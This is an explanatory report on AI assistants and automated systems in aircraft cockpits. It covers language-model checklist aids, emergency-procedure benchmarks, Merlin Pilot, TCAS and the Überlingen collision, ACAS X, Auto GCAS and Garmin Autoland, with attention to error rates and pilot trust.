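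Besides retrieving information, the assistant can suggest the cause of a problem and recommend what to do. In one demonstration, the pilot noticed a fuel imbalance, and the assistant identified a possible leak and listed diversion airports in order of priority. In another, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach, and the assistant advised the pilot to land. Three professional pilots flew both scenarios. Those who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, but three pilots are too few for a comparison, and Schlichting and colleagues don't treat speed as a measure of success.

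In the larger Air Force trial, 24 pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed failures that are hard to interpret. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results and planned to publish them. No paper seems to have appeared by October, so the trial is not yet evidence for or against the assistant.

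The order of the flights will matter when interpreting the results, because pilots might do better on the second one simply from practice. Whether the assistant was ever wrong will matter even more. Beach reports that the team worked extensively to reduce invented answers. That is the right thing to do before a real flight, but it means the trial may provide little evidence of how pilots respond to a bad answer.

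### A search starts from a diagnosis

A checklist is a set of actions for one particular fault, so a pilot who opens one has already judged what is wrong. Fetching a checklist therefore involves more than acquisition, the phase in which errors usually do the least harm. For example, the usual remedy for a fuel imbalance is to feed both engines from the fuller side, but if a leak caused the imbalance, this can send that fuel out through the leak. A pilot who asks for the fuel imbalance procedure could therefore get an accurate copy of the wrong procedure. Searching by similarity makes this more likely because it favours passages that resemble the question. Adding flight data and fault messages to the query, as Schlichting and colleagues do, gives the software some chance of finding a different explanation.

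Pilots also can't ask about faults they haven't noticed. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues put 23 pilots through two simulator scenarios at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, both modelled on real accidents. Eleven of them could question a language model, Claude 3 Opus, with a library of aircraft manuals and runway data. The others had LISA, a program that compares the state of the flight with past accidents and warns the pilot without being asked.

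In the first scenario the engine had partly failed, and the only sign was a gauge showing 2,500 revolutions per minute on take-off instead of at least 2,650. All eleven pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. The comparison somewhat favours LISA, because its designers built it from accident reports and then tested it on recreated accidents. Even so, the language model could not help pilots who saw no reason to consult it.

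In the second scenario, the aircraft's handbook required the flaps to be up for takeoff in the given conditions. Most of the pilots assumed that it would take off better with them slightly extended, as most training aircraft do. Two pilots asked the language model, and both crashed after it gave the answer that suits most training aircraft, even though the correct handbook was in its library.

Arnold and colleagues write that the model led directly to these two crashes. That is hard to establish from their figures, because seven of the eleven pilots crashed in this scenario, including five of the nine who never consulted the model. The more useful finding is that the model's error was hard for the pilots to notice. A pilot can see that a search has failed when it returns an irrelevant page, but a language model that has missed the relevant passage can still write a clear, confident paragraph.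 In this case, the paragraph also matched what the pilots already believed.

### Error rates on aviation material

Claude 3 Opus is now an old model. Brooker and Hughes (2026), in *Pre-Flight*, gave 44 models, some of them released in 2026, the same 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation rules and operations. The best, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly. Aviation professionals who took an informal quiz at a conference scored around 95%. However, half of the questions concern airport ground operations, and Brooker and Hughes found that a few of the apparent errors were mistakes in their answer key.

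*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests emergency procedures more directly. Twelve models operated the switches and levers of two simulated light aircraft, a Cessna 172 and a twin-engine Piper Seminole, while an imagined captain flew. Each model attempted each of 73 emergency tasks three times. A run counted as a success only if the model completed everything the task required without breaking any safety rule from the aircraft's handbook.

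| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Successful runs, best model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% |
| Successful runs, weakest model | 12.3% |
| Tasks on which the best model succeeded all three times | 53.4% |
| Failed runs, all models together | 61% |
| Runs that broke a safety rule, all models together | 11% |

In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical results, such as restarting the engine, but omitted other required steps. The same model had often completed the missing step in another run of the same task. A pilot who has seen such an assistant handle an emergency correctly therefore has only weak evidence that it will do so again.

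The best model's failures also clustered in particular tasks. It succeeded three times in a row on 53.4% of tasks, whereas it would have done so on about 38% (0.726³) if its runs were independent and every task equally hard. Nine of the twelve models failed every time on an electrical fire in the Cessna. A designer could use results like these to block the assistant from emergencies it handles badly.

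A smaller group of errors is more troubling, because each came with a plausible reason. Yuan and colleagues read the failed runs of four models. During an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four closed a cooling flap on the burning engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook says to open it. During a propeller overspeed, three wrongly diagnosed a failed governor because the speed was still above the limit, and so shut down an engine that the handbook says to keep running. In one of these runs, the reading was 2,710 revolutions per minute against a limit of 2,700.

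A pilot might well accept either explanation, since both agree with general knowledge and conflict only with the handbook for that aircraft. The best model succeeded in 40% of runs on the group of tasks where such shared reasons appeared, compared with 80% on control tasks. Across the twelve models, success on the first group rose much less with overall ability than success on the other tasks. Newer models may already omit fewer steps, but if this pattern holds, errors that sound reasonable will disappear more slowly.

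These rates don't apply directly to the Stanford assistant, because Yuan and colleagues gave the models no handbook text and no way to look up a checklist. Retrieval should help with errors that come from not knowing the aircraft, but it doesn't remove them. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval-augmented systems, cites legal research tools that still invented material in up to 33% of cases, and explains that a retrieved passage can be on the right topic without containing the needed fact. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated answers drawn from an air combat manual. Average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, and the main weakness was the relevance of the retrieved content.

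People with a manual make mistakes too. In a small test by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), a retrieval system answered eight of ten questions about a military manual correctly, matching the score of four human image analysts who could consult it. The system took 7.1 minutes and the analysts 26.5 on average. Speed is the strongest argument for retrieval in a cockpit, and none of these studies contradicts it. But they don't measure how often a pilot with such an assistant ends up in the wrong checklist, compared with a pilot who has only the paper checklist.

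### AIR-DA and the second listener

The Airborne Digital Assistant, or AIR-DA, comes from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. According to DLR (2025), it tracks the pilot's radio communication with ground controllers during taxi and take-off and helps the pilot follow their instructions and clearances. In cruise it supports situation awareness and decision-making, and then it helps prepare the arrival and landing.

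Twenty-one commercial pilots tried AIR-DA in DLR's cockpit simulator in September and October 2025. Each pilot faced three flight situations, once with AIR-DA and once without. DLR tracked their eye movements, recorded their strategic decisions and the effects on workload and situation awareness, and asked about trust afterwards. Each pilot thus served as their own comparison. But a pilot who meets a situation for the second time already knows what is coming, and that alone could improve awareness. Alternating the order would spread this advantage over both conditions but not remove it.

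DLR also wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it sufficiently. It didn't say in its announcement what the pilots were told about AIR-DA, or whether some were told more than others. If they all received the same briefing, DLR can only collect their opinions on this question. In Ternus's study of IPAS, explanations made no significant difference to overall trust. DLR expected to evaluate its data in the following weeks, but it doesn't seem to have published any findings on workload or situation awareness.

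Helping with clearances has one advantage over proposing an airport. The pilot still hears the controller, so there are two independent versions of the instruction, and a disagreement between them shows that one is wrong. This works only if the pilot keeps listening. Reading the display takes less effort than following a busy frequency, so a pilot may come to rely on it if it is nearly always right, and would then have no independent version to compare.

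### What the pilot consents to with "Authorize"

Merlin Pilot, developed by the Boston company Merlin Labs, takes the same radio instructions and acts on them. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a test flight in a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop. A mock controller radioed an instruction, and the system interpreted it and replied in a synthetic voice. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft began to turn.

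The turn is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, so the aircraft keeps its heading if the pilot stays silent. Honeywell, a partner company, calls the pilot an "approver" who can accept, reject or change what the system recommends. The radio reply may be at a higher level, because in CNN's account it comes before the authorisation. If that is the real sequence, the system accepts the instruction on the pilot's behalf, and the controller then expects a turn that the pilot might still refuse.

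Suppose the controller says "heading 240" and the system proposes 210. A pilot who was listening can catch the error immediately, and can also tell whether the call was meant for another aircraft. Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), written for the FAA about an earlier version, describes a screen with a constant stream of interpreted radio calls, which the pilot can compare with what he or she heard. Controllers make mistakes too, and to judge whether the instruction itself is safe, the pilot has to know about the terrain, traffic and weather on the new course. Checking these can take much longer than saying "Authorize", and the pilot's reply sounds the same whether or not he or she has checked.

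Honeywell also describes a wider role, in which Merlin Pilot combines sensor data with instructions from controllers and military command centres to determine the best next action. The pilot can check a relayed instruction against what the controller said, but if the system chose the action itself, there is no spoken instruction to check and the pilot would have to work out an alternative, much as with a recommended diversion airport. Both cases are level 5, but the pilot's consent protects the flight much less when the system makes the choice.

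There is little published evidence on how pilots manage this. Merlin reported on 18 test flights in Alaska, totalling more than 66 hours, and concluded from video and post-flight surveys that voice commands reduced the pilots' workload, but it was testing its own system with its own test pilots. Certification has progressed further. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that New Zealand's aviation authority has accepted the testing evidence for the flight control computer and the automated communication system, one stage short of final compliance. The company also told AIN that it and the authority had settled an open issue about Merlin's machine-learned language processing. Evidence that the software works is necessary, but it doesn't show how often a pilot would notice a misheard heading.

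### The pilots' objection and the developers' reply

The Air Line Pilots Association represents more than 79,000 pilots in the United States and Canada. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that technology can improve safety but will never replace pilots. He considers two well-trained and rested pilots on the flight deck the most important safety feature of any airline flight.

Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, replied that the company is putting AI alongside human pilots and is not "flipping a switch to uncrewed airplanes". He added that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Merlin's chief technology officer, Tim Burns, told Runway Girl Network (*Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights*, 2026) that the company's approach is "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit", and described fully uncrewed civil flight as a very long-term goal.

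This reply covers the near future, but the union is also worried about what comes later. The union has jobs to protect as well as passengers, but there is evidence for its concern. In its 2023 report, Merlin gives the purpose of its system as "reduced-crewed and uncrewed operations". According to FlightGlobal, the company has a contract to demonstrate reduced-crew flying on the MC-130J, a US special operations aircraft. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, similarly describes AIR-DA as an enabler of reduced crews and single-pilot operations.

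George's 80% figure includes the accidents that people caused but not those they prevented. It also doesn't show how many of the errors a machine would have avoided without adding new ones. Burns (2026), in *Merlin CTO*, argues that the case for autonomy may be even stronger in the air than on the roads, where human error contributes to nearly 40,000 deaths a year. But Schlichting and colleagues cite an accident rate of one in 1.6 million flights. With so few accidents left to prevent, even a rare new kind of error could cancel the gain.

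The union's strongest point is that replacing a pilot with an assistant removes a check on errors just when the assistant introduces a new source of them. The second pilot is the person most likely to notice that the first has opened the wrong checklist or authorised the wrong heading, and adding an assistant to a crew of two keeps that check in place. The Learjet and AIR-DA studies compared the same pilots with and without an aid, which can show whether the aid helps. To justify a smaller crew, developers would have to compare one pilot who has the assistant with two who don't, and include flights on which the assistant is wrong.

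## Collision-avoidance advisories and the Überlingen accident

Merlin Pilot turns the aircraft only after the pilot consents. Airliners already carry an older agent, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), that gives the pilot commands. It follows fixed rules and has one purpose, which is to command the pilots to climb or descend if air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. A pilot has about five seconds to start carrying out a command, which leaves no time to check it.

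### From transponder replies to a command

TCAS II performs the first three phases of the decision and leaves the fourth to the pilot. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) explains how the system works. In the acquisition phase, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft (radio units that reply with an identity and an altitude) and calculates each aircraft's distance and bearing. In the analysis phase, it recalculates the time until the closest approach every second.

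Above 20,000 feet, a **traffic advisory** comes about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on the display, but pilots should not manoeuvre on this advisory alone. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would still pass too close, the system selects a manoeuvre, which is always vertical, and issues a **resolution advisory** such as "climb, climb". A green arc on the vertical speed indicator shows the pilot what rate to fly, normally 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, the system calls "increase climb" and raises the rate to 2,500.

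The traffic advisory is a status display and the resolution advisory is a command display. When two aircraft are on a collision course, the right manoeuvre for one crew depends on what the other does in the next few seconds, whereas the response to icing involves only one crew. The icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, is therefore a weaker reason to give pilots only traffic advisories.

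### Why both crews have to follow

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and thirty seconds before their paths cross, each starts to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Each moves 750 feet vertically, if we ignore the few seconds it takes to reach that rate. The table gives the vertical distance between them when their paths cross.

| | Aircraft B climbs | Aircraft B descends |
|---|---|---|
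| **Aircraft A climbs** | 0 feet | 1,500 feet |
| **Aircraft A descends** | 1,500 feet | 0 feet |

The aircraft can avoid each other if one climbs and the other descends. Either aircraft can be the one to climb, but the crews have no time to agree on which. If each crew picked a direction at random, they would pick the same one half the time. The two TCAS computers therefore exchange messages through the transponders to ensure that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both computers select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the transponders' addresses determines which one changes.

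If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the aircraft lose half the separation, leaving 750 feet. They lose all of it if that crew manoeuvres against its advisory. In that case the other crew flies into danger by correctly following its own advisory, and nothing in that advisory indicates the danger.

### The last fifty seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on courses that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU used the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer to reconstruct what followed.

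| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | His instruction ends, and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second the Tupolev's TCAS calls "climb, climb" and the Boeing's calls "descend, descend". |
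| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting down. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says climb." The instructor, who is in command, replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| 21:35:02 | 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it immediately. |
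| 21:35:05 | 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing's TCAS calls "increase descent", and the captain complies. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller doesn't hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS calls "increase climb". The aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in altitude. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | They collide at 34,890 feet. |

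Nobody survived. BFU found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly to the advisory.

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for over a minute and, after the traffic advisory, probably expected to have to manoeuvre. The controller's instruction fit that expectation, and they were already acting on it when the resolution advisory came. The copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, twice pointed out that the two conflicted. In the flight-planning experiments, an early suggestion similarly affected how people assessed what came later, although at Überlingen the early suggestion came from a person and the later one from a machine.

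The controller's second instruction ended the crew's discussion about the advisory. The BFU believes that the crew had not acknowledged the first instruction because they were disagreeing about what to do, and the controller repeated it because they had not acknowledged it. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, to the left. The instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

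### What the controller could not see

The controller was alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that management had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. He tried seven times to telephone the airport there, but the main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup was faulty.

The same maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. An audible warning went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. They could have broadcast on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller first.

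The controller's radar picture updated every twelve seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not appear on it until 21:35:24. Equipment that could have sent TCAS advisories to the ground automatically was not yet in use. When he saw the Tupolev start down, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

From what he could see, that was not an unreasonable conclusion. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original level when the aircraft collided, so they would probably have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. But the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction while the Boeing crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended.

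This is an interaction risk, a hazard that arises from how human and agent affect each other. The TCAS computers worked as designed. The BFU calculated that the controller should have given his instruction a minute earlier to preserve the required separation, but the late instruction alone would not have caused the collision.

### Two authorities and no agreed order

The crew in the Tupolev had to know whose instruction counted. These were some of the texts in force at the time.

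| Source | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Tupolev flight manual, on collisions | Lookout and obeying controllers are "the most important tool"; TCAS is "an additional instrument" |
| Tupolev flight manual, on using TCAS | Prohibits manoeuvres contrary to an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is "a backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a clearance, except in an emergency |
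| Procedures of ICAO, the UN aviation agency | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" |
| Technical annex by ICAO | Manoeuvres opposite to an advisory "must be avoided" |
| Leaflet by the European regulators' joint body | If the two conflict, "the pilot should follow the RA" |

The leaflet and the manufacturer's guide specified which instruction took priority, but the crew's own manual did not. It called the response to "climb, climb" a recommendation, although it also prohibited descending against the advisory, as the crew did. BFU named this descent as an immediate cause of the accident, and rules that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" as a systemic cause.

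A Russian right-of-way rule added to the confusion. Under that rule, a pilot who saw another aircraft to the left at the same level had to descend, and one who saw it to the right had to climb. TCAS selected the opposite for both aircraft at Überlingen. German rules applied there, and the BFU concluded that right of way did not matter in practice because neither crew could judge the other's path by eye at night. Even so, a crew trained on the Russian rule may have found it natural to descend.

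The rules for controllers had a similar gap. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft once it left its clearance to follow an advisory. For the Boeing, that happened within seconds of 21:34:56. Authority had passed from the controller to the Boeing's crew, but the controller didn't know that and continued to direct the other aircraft.

### A ranking of authority, and a way to reverse

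ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller instructs them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre against it. This gives pilots less freedom to judge individual cases, but that seems right for this decision, because they can't know the most important fact, which is what advisory the other aircraft's pilots have received.

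Engineers also changed the collision-avoidance system. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could in principle reverse an advisory, for example from "descend" to "climb", if the other crew did not follow theirs, but it did not do so at Überlingen. Developers had designed an improvement before the accident, and in EUROCONTROL's simulation it reversed the Boeing's advisory early enough to avoid the collision if the crew responded. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a 2004 proposal sought to correct weaknesses in the reversal logic when one aircraft does not follow its advisory.

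The new logic became part of version 7.1. FAA slides show that Europe required this version on all aircraft covered by its mandate only from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the accident. Version 7.1 also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that many pilots who heard the old command had increased their rate of climb or descent when they should have reduced it.

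Reversing an advisory makes the system more tolerant of a crew that disobeys, but it demands more of the crew that obeyed. The Boeing's pilots would have had to pull out of a descent that the same system had ordered and that they had just steepened. Following the new advisory would have required more trust in the system than following the first.

### How often crews follow advisories

Crews may not follow a rule even when it is clear. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 1,176 first advisories that had lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. One of their two methods allows the pilot five seconds to react and then a normal rate of acceleration. The table shows what crews were doing eight seconds after the advisory, according to that method.

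| Advisory | Number | Followed | Weak response | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All of these | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The other, stricter method gives much worse figures. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* reports that crews followed only 38% of advisories, and *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, adds that 34% manoeuvred in the opposite direction. The second figure overstates the problem because this method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed limits. An aircraft that was climbing fast when its crew received "level off" can count as opposite simply because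 it has not yet slowed enough. The method in the table counts a response as opposite only if the crew changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction, which lowers the share to 1%. Deliberate manoeuvres against an advisory, as at Überlingen, therefore seem rare.

Failing to respond is more common, and slow reactions don't explain most of it. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, none was following it after twelve. Twenty had still done nothing, two were moving the wrong way, and the advisory had ended for the other thirteen. Crews in level flight, as both were at Überlingen, did particularly badly, with only two of 38 following a climb or descend advisory within eight seconds, though the numbers are small and radar timing is uncertain by up to four seconds.

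Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews fail to comply, but they mention a common belief that pilots told to level off often wait until they reach the altitude their controller assigned. If so, these pilots still put the controller's clearance above the advisory, which is a milder form of the old conflict of authority. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also warns of pilots who hesitate because of their clearance or fear of later scrutiny by the regulator.

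Some of these crews may have been right that no collision was coming. Many level-off advisories occur when two aircraft approach each other quickly but are due to level off 1,000 feet apart. In 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so a crew that did nothing was usually not interfering with another crew's coordinated manoeuvre. But crews can't reliably tell which case they are in. Among the close encounters, crews who followed a descend advisory passed 393 feet from the other aircraft on average, compared with 250 feet for those who didn't respond. These averages come from five and nine cases respectively, so they are only weak evidence of a benefit.

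Lack of practice probably contributes. The data contain about one advisory per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years. The Tupolev's pilots had never responded to a real advisory and, unlike the Boeing's pilots, had no simulator training on the system.

### Giving the fourth phase to the autopilot

If the first three phases work and pilots often get the fourth wrong, an obvious remedy is to automate the fourth too. Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function does this. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory arrives, it flies the required climb or descent. If the autopilot is off, the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the main display, shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre. The crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time. According to the press report *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus put such equipment on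 the A380 and A350 partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly.

The time saved matters because at 1,500 feet per minute, a five-second delay in reacting reduces separation by 125 feet. More importantly, if the crew freezes or fails to notice the advisory, the aircraft now moves out of the way with this function, whereas before it would have stayed on a collision course.

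This function might not have saved the Tupolev, however. Its crew switched off the autopilot's vertical control to follow the controller's instruction in the same second that the advisory arrived. The function would have given them better guidance for the climb, but they had decided not to climb. Automating the action helps crews who respond slowly or imprecisely, but it can't resolve conflicting instructions once a pilot has taken the controls to obey someone else.

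*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a simulator study in which pilots complied fully in about 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Having the autopilot fly the advisory raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Perhaps pilots intervened because the autopilot seemed to be taking them towards the traffic, an understandable but dangerous reaction.

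When the autopilot flies an advisory, the aircraft manoeuvres on data that nobody has checked. If a transponder reports the wrong altitude, the computer may select the wrong direction, and the autopilot will promptly fly it. Pilots flying by hand could also follow a wrong advisory, but the manoeuvre did not begin until they acted, whereas now they have to recognise the error and interrupt a manoeuvre in progress. They will also get even less practice at flying advisories by hand, which they will still have to do when the autopilot is off.

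### ACAS X and the optimised table

The successor to TCAS II, called ACAS X, changes how the machine selects the manoeuvre. Engineers wrote and adjusted the rules of TCAS II by hand. For ACAS X, they instead describe how aircraft are likely to move and assign a cost to each undesirable event. A collision costs the most, and an unnecessary alert or a reversal costs much less. A computer then calculates, before the system ever flies, the expected cost of each possible advisory in each situation:

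$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *s* is the situation, including the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time left, and *a* is an advisory or silence. The immediate cost is *c*, and *P* is the probability that the situation becomes *s′* a moment later. The last term is calculated on the assumption that the system will choose the lowest-cost option from then on. The results go into a large table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, allowing for sensor errors, and looks up the lowest-cost option.

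A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 2 to an alert. If the chance of collision is 1 in 1,000 without an advisory and 1 in 10,000 with an advisory to climb, the expected penalty is 10 without the advisory and 1 + 2 = 3 with it, so the system issues the advisory. If both chances are ten times smaller, the expected penalties are 1 and 2.1, so the system stays silent. Raising the alert penalty to 12 would keep it silent in the first case too.

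ACAS X is therefore a goal-driven agent, but a restricted one that does not learn in flight. Its designers can test the finished table in millions of simulated encounters. Its main advantage over TCAS II is a better balance between missed threats and needless alerts. Fewer needless alerts might also improve compliance, since crews would have less reason to doubt the ones they receive. The advisories stay much the same, and ACAS X coordinates with aircraft that still carry TCAS II.

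In return, safety depends on the costs and the model of how aircraft move. An engineer can look up what the table will advise in a given situation, but the advice comes from a calculation over a great many possible futures and can't be taught to pilots as a rule. The model also includes how pilots respond. If the designers assume that crews respond promptly, the table may alert too late for crews like those in the European data. If they allow for slow crews, it has to alert earlier and more often, and more of the alerts will be unnecessary. An autopilot that flies the advisory makes the response easier to predict, if the crew leaves it on.

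## Systems that act without asking: Auto GCAS, Garmin Autoland and MCAS

Airbus's function flies a collision-avoidance manoeuvre by itself, but only if the crew has left the autopilot on. Three other rule-based systems can act without the pilot's consent. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter away from the ground, Garmin Autoland chooses an airport and lands there, and MCAS lowers the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving twelve pilots. MCAS contributed to two accidents that killed 346 people. The table describes the version of MCAS that Boeing first delivered.

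| | Auto GCAS | Garmin Autoland | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid hitting the ground | Land when the pilot can't | Keep the controls from getting lighter near a stall |
| Trigger | The last usable escape path is about to meet the terrain | A button, or signs that the pilot isn't responding | A high angle of attack, with flaps up and autopilot off |
| Main inputs | GPS, attitude sensors, terrain map | GPS, weather, fuel, terrain and runway data | One angle-of-attack sensor |
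| Limits | Full control for a few seconds | Full control until the aircraft stops | 2.5° of tail movement each time, with no limit on repeats |
| What the pilot is told | Markers on the display close in beforehand | Spoken and written messages | Nothing, though a wheel beside the pilots turns |
| How the pilot stops it | A switch on the stick | The autopilot disconnect button | Trim switches for five seconds, or cutout switches for good |

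All three systems belong at level 6 or above on the ten-level scale. The scale doesn't distinguish them much further because it leaves out how much a system can do before someone stops it and whether it stays stopped.

### Auto GCAS: acting at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Older systems only warned the pilot. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011), Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues argued that any further large reduction in these accidents would need a system that also flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

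Auto GCAS continually calculates the recovery path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and does nothing while the path clears the ground.

Some invented numbers show how late it can wait. A fighter is diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Once the wings are level, the height it loses in the pull-up is roughly

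$$h = \frac{V^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

where *V* is the speed, *γ* the dive angle, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *n* the strength of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. At 5 g, the aircraft needs about 137 metres. A test pilot who worked on the system told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had produced a figure of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until only 1.5 seconds remain before the last possible pull-up, it acts at 287 metres in this example.

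By the time Auto GCAS acts, a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would normally have reacted, so its activation suggests that the pilot is unconscious or doesn't know where the ground is. If it acted ten seconds earlier, it would often interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, explains that waiting this long requires an extremely agile recovery.

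According to the FAA VAIL Project, the designers also ranked the system's requirements, putting "Do No Harm" first, "Do Not Interfere" second, and preventing collisions after both. If Auto GCAS can't verify the aircraft's attitude, it switches itself off, even though it might then miss a real collision. This order makes sense because an F-16 that wrongly rolls and pulls near the ground is much more dangerous than one without Auto GCAS, which is no more dangerous than F-16s were before 2014.

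The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots was unconscious, so no warning or recommendation could have helped him. Jackman's (2016) *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes this as the fourth confirmed save. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, but the laboratory helped to develop the system. A count of saves also leaves out activations that needlessly disrupted a flight, so it can't show how well the system meets its second requirement.

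Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which covers the first year of their research. Most pilots trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but they kept what the researchers considered a healthy scepticism. They did not think an activation damaged their reputation, which matters because a pilot who fears embarrassment has a motive to switch the system off. The study also found that the markers shown before an activation could change how pilots fly. For example, pilots might start using the markers to judge how low they can safely fly, although the markers are meant to show that the system is about to intervene.

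Larger aircraft have to act earlier, when the pilots might still have a good reason for their flight path. An airliner pulling out of the same dive at only 2 g would need about 546 metres, four times as much as the fighter. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* proposes that a heavy aircraft calculate three or five escape paths, including turns, wait until all of them are blocked, and then take the one with the longest time to collision. This delays the intervention, since a valley to the left may remain open after a straight climb has become impossible.

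One version of Auto GCAS for light aircraft activated unnecessarily on more than 30% of the flights in its evaluation, especially near airports, where aircraft have to approach the ground. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no near-term plans to put such a system on airliners.

### Autoland and two pilots who were not incapacitated

Garmin Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start by itself when the pilot doesn't respond. It picks an airport, tells controllers and passengers what it is doing, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. The system thus makes the choice of airport, which the diversion aids left to the crew. A pilot who recovers can take over by disconnecting the autopilot.

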